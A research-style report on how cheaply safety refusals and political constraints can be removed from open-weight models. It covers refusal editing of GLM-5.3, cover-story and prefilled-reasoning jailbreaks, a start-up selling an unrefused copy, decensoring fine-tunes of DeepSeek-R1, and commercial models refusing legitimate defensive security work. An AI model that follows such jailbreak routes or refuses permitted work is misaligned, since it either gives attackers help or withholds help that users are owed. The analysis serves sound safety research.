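# How Long Value Constraints Last in AI Models Whose Weights Are Public

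## What open weights are and what it means for a constraint to last

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. These weights are numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Its knowledge and behavior depend on the values of its weights. The American company OpenAI published one such model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters, which fit in a file of about 61 gibibytes, and it runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor), but anyone with a decent connection can download the file in an afternoon.

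People often call such models "open source", but by the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most are only open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. The difference hardly affects how long a constraint lasts, since a person needs only the weights to change the model.

Developers train these models to refuse some requests and, in some countries, to follow political rules. Both are value constraints, meaning trained dispositions that limit what a model will say or do. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove these constraints. How much effort that takes is an open question. The answer matters because a constraint that only a national laboratory could remove needs different rules from one that a hobbyist can remove over a weekend.

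### How a constraint gets into the weights

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and skills. After this stage, the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In post-training, the developers turn it into an assistant. One method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. The developers supply prompts with the replies they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies they rated highly more probable.

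To teach a model to refuse, a developer includes harmful requests in the training examples and rewards the model for declining them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the company's written safety policies and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A developer can train in a political constraint the same way, using examples that pair a question about a forbidden event with a change of subject or the official account of it. A model can also lean towards an official line because its pre-training text did. The training algorithm works the same way whether the examples concern nerve agents or a banned protest, so there is reason to expect evidence about one sort of constraint to bear on the other, though how far it does is an empirical question.

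OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training text for gpt-oss and, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), roughly halved several biology-related datasets. If a model never learns the material, there is no refusal to remove. If it is trained to refuse after learning the material, it still holds that knowledge in the same weights as the refusal.

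### Safeguards outside the weights

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, it also uses other programs and staff to guard against misuse. An input filter screens each request before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the reply. Monitoring software looks for patterns of abuse across many conversations, and the company can ban an account. None of these safeguards is in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns businesses that they may have to build extra safeguards to match the protection around its hosted products.

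If a chatbot's website deletes an answer about a banned subject, a filter on the site may have removed it. In that case, a downloaded copy of the model that answers freely has not lost a constraint, because the constraint was never in the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model or trace an incident to a user. A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for every user at once, but a corrected version of an open-weight model helps only those who install it. The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a release with more than three million downloads a month that OpenAI cannot reverse. Download sites can delete their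 copies, which stops many casual users but not someone who already has the file.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over who can use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer. A company that hosts a model can try to tell these groups apart, but all of them can download weights that are public.

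A developer can postpone these losses. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the rival developer Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the model came out without meaningful safeguards. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, safety training is "the only mitigation that continues to apply". This is slightly too strong, since knowledge that a developer kept out of the training data also stays out, but it is about right for a model that has the dangerous knowledge. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly counts refusal training among the few techniques that remain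 after release, and notes that it is often easy to reverse.

### Losing a constraint by accident and on purpose

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in a way that weakens a constraint. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental tampering, where someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect, from malicious tampering, where the harmful behaviour is the aim. For political constraints, "deliberate" is a better word than "malicious", because a person who removes an official line may only want accurate answers.

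Accidental loss is common. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing such damage, tested four small models after fine-tuning on up to five kinds of ordinary material: mathematics, programming, medicine, law and general instructions. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 scored lower on a combined measure of refusal than the models they came from. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the subject, so a company can't predict it from the subject alone. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that training on harmless medical questions left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta refusing only 62 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests in three standard test sets. A hospital could use such a model for months without noticing the problem, because nobody there would be asking it for anything harmful.

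Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had lost safety behaviour, while UltraMedical had consistently gained some. Developers who take care can apparently specialise a model and leave its refusals intact.

Accidental losses of a constraint give some indication of how much effort it takes to remove one deliberately. If a company can lose a third of its model's refusals while trying to do something else, a person who sets out to remove them will hardly need more effort.

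### A definition of durability

Durability is the least cost at which someone can remove a constraint and still have a capable model. To state this exactly, let *m* be any modification of the released model. Write *c*(*m*) for what it costs, *H*(*m*) for the modified model's harmful compliance, *U*(*m*) for its utility, and *U*₀ for the utility of the model as released. Then the durability of the constraint is

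*D*(*h*, *e*) = min { *c*(*m*) : *H*(*m*) ≥ *h* and *U*(*m*) ≥ (1 − *e*) × *U*₀ }

or, in words, the cost of the cheapest modification that brings harmful compliance up to a level *h* while utility falls by no more than a fraction *e*.

Cost is the least settled of these quantities. Casper and colleagues note that researchers count it in training steps, fragments of text, computing or effort, and the choice of unit can make a defence look stronger than it is. Thousands of training steps, for example, may take only minutes to run and cost tens of dollars. GPU-hours are easier to compare, but they leave out skilled labour and the work of gathering training examples. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can strip a model of its constraints and republish it, after which an ordinary user needs only to download the result. *D* is therefore the cost of producing the first unconstrained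 copy.

Harmful compliance is the degree to which a model does what the constraint forbids. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) measured it by giving each model 1,000 harmful requests and having a second model score every reply from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to the person asking. For a political constraint, the natural equivalent is the share of questions on the forbidden subject that the model answers directly. The level *h* is a choice, because a model that helps with one harmful request in three may be unacceptable to its developer but still too unreliable to be useful to a criminal.

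Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, usually measured by a benchmark score. Hossain and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and set *e* at 10 per cent. One test is a rough measure of general ability, but they checked it against others. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. The loss is measured from the model as released, so *e* doesn't include any earlier damage from the developer's own protective training.

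The minimum runs over all modifications, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because the attacker moves second. As Zloczower and colleagues put it, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then studies the published weights and picks both the method and the budget. One extreme modification is to discard the weights and train a new model without the constraint. The threat model in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) excludes attackers who spend a large share of the original pre-training compute, because they could build their own model. Training a new model therefore sets a ceiling on durability, around 2.1 million GPU-hours plus data and staff for gpt-oss-120b, and the important question is how far below that ceiling the real figure lies.

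The condition on utility is there because enough crude damage to the weights will stop a model from refusing but will also make it useless. A scoring program may still mark the damaged model as compliant. One attacked model in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues ended at 25.5 per cent on mostly four-option questions, about the score expected from guessing. Such a model can't help someone who wants to carry out a cyberattack, so counting this as a removal would make constraints look easier to defeat than they are. Hossain and colleagues call the condition a practical safeguard and say it may not be a requirement for every attack. That seems right, because it takes little ability to write abusive messages or a plain statement of what happened at a banned protest, and a larger *e* is reasonable for purposes like these.

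In an invented example, a released model complies with 4 per cent of harmful requests and scores 70 on a test of ability. With *h* at 80 per cent and *e* at 10 per cent, a successful removal must leave a score of at least 63. Three modifications are known.

| Modification | Cost in GPU-hours | Harmful compliance | Utility score | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 95% | 41 | No, utility is too low |
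| B | 12 | 88% | 66 | Yes |
| C | 200 | 97% | 70 | Yes |

The constraint's durability is 12 GPU-hours, the compute that modification B needs. A needs less but damages the model too much to qualify. C gives a better result than B but needs more compute, so it does not affect the durability. Durability also depends on the thresholds. If *h* rises to 95 per cent, B no longer qualifies and durability rises to 200. If *e* rises to 50 per cent, A qualifies and durability falls to 3. Suppose that a month later somebody finds a modification that meets the original conditions for 5 GPU-hours. The durability was never more than 5, so the constraint has not weakened, and 12 was only the best estimate so far.

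### What evidence can establish about it

A documented case of removal puts an upper limit on a constraint's durability. If somebody removed the constraint with 12 GPU-hours of compute, the minimum needed can't be higher. This inference requires measurements of the modified model's compliance and utility as well as the compute used. Without them, the model is evidence of little more than an attempt. A documented case also shows that removal happened outside a laboratory, with whatever skill and equipment the person who modified the model had.

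Counts of modified models are only indirect evidence of the minimum effort needed to remove a constraint. A large count suggests that many people found the effort manageable. But a thousand copies may all come from a single removal, so a count is better evidence of how far unconstrained models have spread than of how much effort the first removal took.

Experiments give the tightest upper limits because they can measure cost, compliance and utility together. Many of them reverse the definition by holding the attacker's budget roughly fixed and looking for the most harmful model the attacker can produce. Hossain and colleagues, for example, tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10 per cent limit on lost utility. Lower limits are much harder to establish, because the defender has to show that no attack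 works, and a list of failed attacks can't prove that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Zloczower and colleagues also warn that resistance at one training budget is weak evidence of resistance at a larger one.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works if the attacks were strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to check their strength. The tester builds a version of the defence with a deliberate weakness and runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails to exploit that weakness, its failure against the real defence is very little evidence that the defence works. Both of these papers concern manipulated inputs rather than altered weights, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

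The missing lower limit could in principle come from a proof that every modification below a certain level of effort must fail. Such a proof would have to cover every kind of modification. A theorem about fine-tuning would leave out refusal editing, in which someone alters the weights directly, without ordinary retraining, so that the model mostly stops refusing. On the upper limit, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort required.

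## Cases in which safety refusals were removed from released models

The most closely measured public case is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI). Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company warned that it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

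The cyber skills that worried Z.ai came from post-training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai's documentation describes the skills as emergent and faster to develop than expected, but Axios reports instead that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found a similar jump, rating GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026).

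Z.ai published the full model's weights on 28 August, a day after those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The full model has about 753 billion parameters and takes up 1,508 gigabytes, although KIberblick estimates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a compressed copy. The licence lets people alter the model and sell the result. Only businesses that host models for others and take more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Z.ai had acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified the public weights.

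*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The earliest with a firm date came from a start-up in Palo Alto, which put it on sale on 31 August, according to a 3 September report in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. This version lacked most of the original's refusals and went on sale three days after Z.ai finished a fourteen-day process of preparing the weights for release.

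### What the removal cost Anthropic

Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals itself and published its analysis on 29 September. According to Vonk's account of that analysis, Anthropic's researchers used refusal editing and spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth roughly $4,400. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2 and 12 per cent afterwards. Its results on science questions did not drop. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200.

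The first pair of figures sets an upper limit on durability, because 2,200 GPU-hours were enough to remove the refusals. The second pair is a forecast, so it doesn't lower that limit, but it is believable because a first attempt usually includes a lot of trial and error. Both work out at $2 per GPU-hour, which covers hired processors but not the researchers' salaries. OpenAI used about a thousand times as many GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, a model less than a sixth the size of GLM-5.3.

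The measurements fit the definition of durability only loosely. A model that has stopped refusing may still give poor help, so a refusal rate of 2 to 12 per cent does not necessarily mean harmful compliance of 88 to 98 per cent. Science questions are also an indirect test of utility when the feared use is writing attack code. An edit that preserves one skill will probably preserve the other, but testing the model's ability to build exploits before and after the edit would provide better evidence.

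Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 would attack a critical system in a simulated world when asked. The model refused a plain request. Anthropic then tried three ways around the refusal, with 50 trials of each variant. The model complied in 64 per cent of trials when told that it was taking part in a security exercise, and in 92 per cent when the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The copy with edited weights complied in every trial.

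The cover story costs nothing and needs no access to the weights, so the constraint was already weak before anyone tampered with it. The $4,400 bought a model that complies every time instead of two times in three. That reliability is useful to an attacker who wants to leave an agent running unattended for hours, because a single refusal can halt the job, but it matters much less to someone who can ask again.

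Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. By Vonk's account, though, the researchers could try only the cover story on Claude, because Anthropic's interface doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or change its weights. The comparison is good evidence that keeping weights private blocks the other two routes, but it is little evidence about whether Anthropic's refusal training would last any longer than Z.ai's if the weights were public. Anthropic could find out by editing a copy of Claude to remove its refusals and publishing the number of GPU-hours it took. Without a figure like that, nobody can tell whether GLM-5.3's refusals were unusually easy to remove or about as durable as other models'.

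### Two interested parties

Anthropic has a commercial reason to find that open weights are dangerous, because it does not publish its own and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk also notes that the analysis leaves out the two weeks in which Z.ai held the weights back, and that it ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with those of Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who wants American companies to release more open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because open models need chips to run.

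Anthropic's figures are probably reliable on the main point, because anyone with a few thousand dollars can download the same weights and repeat the work, so a badly wrong number would be easy to expose. Altered versions also appeared within days, which suggests that removal was cheap, since small groups seldom have large computing budgets to spend on a newly released model. Anthropic's wording is less reliable. It wrote that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", which a casual reader will take to mean that there were none, but a model that refuses nine in ten clearly harmful requests has had some safety training.

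Z.ai's account is harder to check. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai said it delayed the release to finish safety evaluations and security hardening. KIberblick observes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. That would require comparing the 14 August version of the model with the weights released on 28 August, and only Z.ai and perhaps its partners had the earlier version. Vonk thinks both companies may be right, since Z.ai could have added refusals that were later removed. If so, the hardening protected the model against people who use it as released but did very little against people who edit it.

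The delay may have helped defenders more than the hardening did. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them serious, and that Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Limiting the model to vetted partners for two weeks gives them time to repair some of the flaws it can find, even if its refusals are later removed.

### Why CAISI's scores differ from Anthropic's

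The importance of removing GLM-5.3's refusals depends on how capable the model is. In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date but placed it clearly behind the best American models, by about four months on a combined measure. In an analysis published on 29 September, Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had judged too dangerous to release publicly.

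The raw scores Vonk reports look even further apart. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1 per cent, while Anthropic counted 50 successes in 410 attempts (12 per cent).

Most of this gap comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted an attempt only if it ended in a complete exploit. CAISI let the model try each task three times, kept the best attempt, and gave partial credit. A model with a 12 per cent chance of completing any given task on each try has about a 32 per cent chance (1 − 0.88³) of completing it at least once in three tries. The real increase is smaller if the successes cluster on a few easy tasks. Partial credit raises the score further by counting tasks on which the model made progress but never finished.

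When CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it counted the ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached each milestone toward an exploit. A model that passed the early milestones on every task and never finished one would score zero under Anthropic's method but could score respectably with partial credit. CAISI's method is better for tracking how close a model is to a dangerous skill, and Anthropic's is better for estimating how often an attacker would end up with a working exploit.

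Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier and which produced 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts. CAISI used the best American results available in September, including a perfect score on ExploitBench and 44.4 per cent on a second test, ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 per cent. The two verdicts are closer than they sound, because a model four months behind the current best should perform roughly like the best model of five months ago. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a somewhat longer lag.

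Tests by Irregular, a security firm that is neither a government body nor a rival developer, support the same conclusion. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

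CAISI and Anthropic both switched off the American models' safeguards for their comparisons. That is the right way to compare ability, but it leaves out a difference in access. A criminal can't rent Mythos Preview with its safeguards off, but can get GLM-5.3 that way by paying for the edit, or for free once someone else has posted a copy. Vonk describes a session in which GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

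### Selling a model without refusals

Most people still lack the hardware to run GLM-5.3. KIberblick therefore argues that the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines implied, since anyone who can afford the machine could already have paid $20 for a hosted model. However, hosted models come with filters and the threat of a ban. The Palo Alto start-up removed both the hardware requirement and these restrictions by running its modified copy on its own servers and selling access.

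The start-up kept some limits. In Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot make images or video. But the company advertises the model for offensive cyber work that others refuse. It told customers that the original model's reasoning and programming ability were unchanged, and cited its own benchmark scores. It also said it had removed the refusals itself. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company can verify this, and that other altered versions of GLM-5.3 were already public by early September.

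For ordinary access, the company does not ask for standard proof of identity or keep prompts or replies. It argues that identity checks are bad at telling legitimate users from abusive ones, and that access barriers would shut out smaller providers. Keeping no records protects the secrets of a customer who is testing a bank's systems, but an investigator may also find nothing after an attack.

Critics responded within days. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the product a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found it alarming that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. A voluntary federal testing scheme announced in August exempted open models. The company's co-founder replied that defenders need to imitate attackers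 to "move as fast as possible", according to a summary by SC Media.

The co-founder is right that refusals hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach of its systems, the American models it consulted refused to help. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2. KIberblick mentions that a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in a volunteer programmer's own software. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about security and biology.

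But these examples support a narrower conclusion than the one the start-up draws. Axios does not report that Hugging Face had to alter GLM-5.2 before using it. Defenders can also apply for vetted access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. Registration is slow and excludes people without an institution, but that is a poor reason to sell the same capability to customers whom the seller has chosen not to identify.

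### Earlier cases and the time they took

OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy of gpt-oss before releasing the model. To study worst-case risks, the company trained the copy to refuse almost no unsafe requests while keeping its benchmark scores, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because the altered copy stayed below the high-risk threshold in the company's own rules. The decision thus assumed that the refusals would be lost and rested on what the model could do without them.

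On 13 August 2025, eight days after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, published an altered version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Morris wanted to recover an approximation of the model before post-training. A model at that stage continues any text it receives instead of responding as an assistant. Most of the refusals disappeared along with the other assistant behavior. The evidence for this was mainly a set of examples and did not include a refusal rate on a standard set of requests.

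GLM-5.2 had fewer safety refusals to remove. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and 22 days later CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its safeguards as mixed. The unmodified model would help to develop exploits, and people running it on their own machines could get round the safeguards it did have. We can learn little about the durability of cybersecurity constraints from a modified copy of a model like this, because the original had almost no constraint in that area.

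| Model | Weights public | Dated removal | Interval | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's internal copy | Before release | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Morris's version, 13 August 2025 | 8 days | Morris, mainly by examples |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Start-up's hosted version, 31 August 2026 | 3 days | The seller |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Anthropic's analysis, 29 September 2026 | 32 days to publication | Anthropic |

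Each interval is an upper limit, because someone may have removed the refusals earlier and kept the modified model private. The intervals also depend on how many people want a model. A famous model attracts attempts within hours, while hobbyists may take months to try an obscure one, even if its refusals could be removed in an afternoon. So the table can't be used to rank the models by durability. It does show that developers are unlikely to have a few months after release to watch for problems and prepare a response before someone removes the refusals.

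### Missing failures and self-graded successes

No disinterested party measured the modified model in any of these cases. OpenAI was assessing its own product, Anthropic was assessing a competitor's, and the start-up was assessing a product it wanted to sell. People who post altered models for free have less money at stake but still like to report success. They can choose the test requests, decide what counts as a refusal, and leave out any benchmark on which the model got worse. A low refusal rate is the easiest result to produce, and it is the least informative if reported without a utility score.

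Public cases include no failed attempts, because someone who spends a weekend on a model and ends up with gibberish has no reason to publish it. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of attempts succeed. That share matters a good deal for predicting what an ordinary person would have to spend, though it doesn't affect durability, which is a minimum cost. If one attempt in ten works, a success costs on average about ten times as much as a single run, but the published figure covers only the run that worked.

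Some successful removals are also missing from the record. A criminal group or intelligence agency that removes a model's refusals for its own use will not publish the result or report how much compute it took. These hidden cases could include removals that took less compute than any on record, which would make the true durability of GLM-5.3's refusals lower than 2,200 GPU-hours.

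## Cases in which political constraints were removed from released models

Removing GLM-5.3's safety refusals has an obvious effect, because the model starts doing things it used to decline. Political constraints are harder to detect because a model can follow them without refusing to answer, by giving a fluent answer that matches the government's position.

Chinese law gives developers a reason to train political constraints into their models. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers must build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values" and produce true and reliable output, and the political requirement tends to take precedence when the two conflict. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, traces the duty to filter content to a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on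 online content, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

At the Chinese company DeepSeek, the constraints tightened as its models became popular. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) draws on a test in which the non-profit SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions to successive DeepSeek models. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) answered 52 per cent of them completely, the reasoning model R1 (January 2025) answered 30 per cent, and the update R1-0528 (May 2025) answered 2 per cent, or one question. DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on the same base as V3, so the tightening probably came from post-training. China Media Project attributes it to official interest in the company, since 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for public services by the end of February 2025. This is an inference, though the timing fits.

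### Refusal, evasion and the official position

DeepSeek's models show political constraints in three ways. They refuse some questions, as when R1 replies to a question about Tiananmen Square that it cannot answer. They also evade questions. When China Media Project asked R1-0528 in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model replied that China does not comment on American domestic affairs. R1 can also state the Chinese government's position at length. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote a paragraph declaring that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

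R1 censors far more often by reciting an official position than by refusing to answer. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 recited an official position in response to 97.3 per cent of them and refused to answer the other 2.7 per cent. A test that counted only refusals would have missed about 9,760 of the questions.

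The choice of questions also affects measurements of whether political constraints have been removed. Naseh and colleagues first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 per cent of them, because many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. Anyone who used that set to test a modified model could mistake lost safety refusals for lost political ones.

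Refusals and recited official positions may not be equally durable. Once a model stops refusing, it can draw on what it learned in pre-training. A model that recites an official position has to learn to assert something else, so someone has to choose what it will say instead.

R1 already seems to have most of the facts, which DeepSeek's training evidently suppressed without erasing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, and in nearly every case the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. They also got the unmodified model to answer 97.86 per cent of their 10,030 questions.

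### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released the best-known revision of R1 in February 2025, within about six weeks of the original. It named the model R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. The company then built a multilingual classifier to find user prompts on those topics and selected 40,000, leaving out any that contained personal information. It paired each prompt with a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. eWeek describes how the two models answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast, while R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of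 Chinese export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested the model more widely with over 1,000 questions in several languages, and had people and AI judges rate the replies for evasion and censorship. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original R1 censored around 85 per cent of the sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. Ability barely changed, with the two models' scores differing by a few tenths of a percentage point on three public benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent, or about a third of one problem. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's public description of the model, concludes that the process "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

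Perplexity did not publish the cost, and its description of the model omits the GPU-hours, the hardware and the training data. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the company did not disclose the sources of its factual answers and reasoning, although it called finding them one of its biggest challenges. The case therefore provides measurements of compliance and utility but can't set an upper limit on durability in GPU-hours. It does show that a well-funded company could do the work in weeks. Naseh and colleagues think training a model of this size is beyond academic budgets.

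Naseh and colleagues also tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service. None of its replies to the 10,030 questions showed censorship as they had defined it, but the replies seemed less accurate than the original model's. For 600 of the questions, they had two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, compare R1 1776's replies with the full answers they had obtained from unmodified R1. o3 rated R1 more accurate in 62.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2 per cent. In one reply, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the democratic manifesto Charter 08, but both claims were false according to GPT-4.1.

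The comparison is limited because AI judges can be wrong about little-known dissidents, the researchers were comparing Perplexity's product with their own method, and a preference between two answers is not an error rate. Still, both judges favored the same side, by margins too large to be chance. Perplexity's published benchmarks could easily have missed the problem, because they mostly test mathematics, reading and general knowledge. A revised model can keep its scores on such tests and still be less reliable on the subjects it was revised to discuss.

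### Other revisions

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a revision of R1 released in April 2025. Microsoft trained R1 on about 350,000 examples in several languages covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples about safety and refusal, for a total more than eleven times what Perplexity used. According to Microsoft, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Unless the company gave R1 documents to work from, this is further evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights.

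Microsoft then tried 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 had blocked. Its revised model answered 99.3 per cent of them. (The published summary says "blocked" here, evidently by mistake.) R1 1776 did equally well, leaving about 23 prompts unanswered, so Perplexity's removal was slightly less complete than its own test had indicated. Microsoft's model gave more relevant answers and avoided a significant drop that Microsoft found in R1 1776's score on school mathematics in Chinese. The four public benchmarks in the published account of R1 1776 would not have shown this drop because they are all in English.

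Microsoft's model complied with fewer of the 320 harmful requests than either R1 or R1 1776. The same training weakened a political constraint and strengthened safety refusals, so the two are at least partly separable.

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing reports in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) that it deleted more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters, including weights it had identified as responsible for political restrictions, and then retrained the smaller model to recover lost accuracy. The retraining makes it hard to know which step removed the restrictions. The company calls the loss of ability minimal but gives no scores, and it illustrates the change in the model's political answers with example replies. It also says it left the safety limits intact, again without figures.

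Multiverse gave more detail in July 2026, in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored*. GLM 5.1 is an earlier relative of GLM-5.3, and Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The revised GLM 5.1 stayed within three points of the original on most benchmarks. On TerminalBench it fell from 42 to 38, a relative loss of 9.5 per cent, which is just inside the 10 per cent limit that Hossain and colleagues used. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 25.60 to 30.16. Removing a political constraint should not make a model better at programming, so either the retraining improved this skill or the scores vary by several points from run to run.

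| Revision | Method | Developer's political test | Reported result | Reported ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
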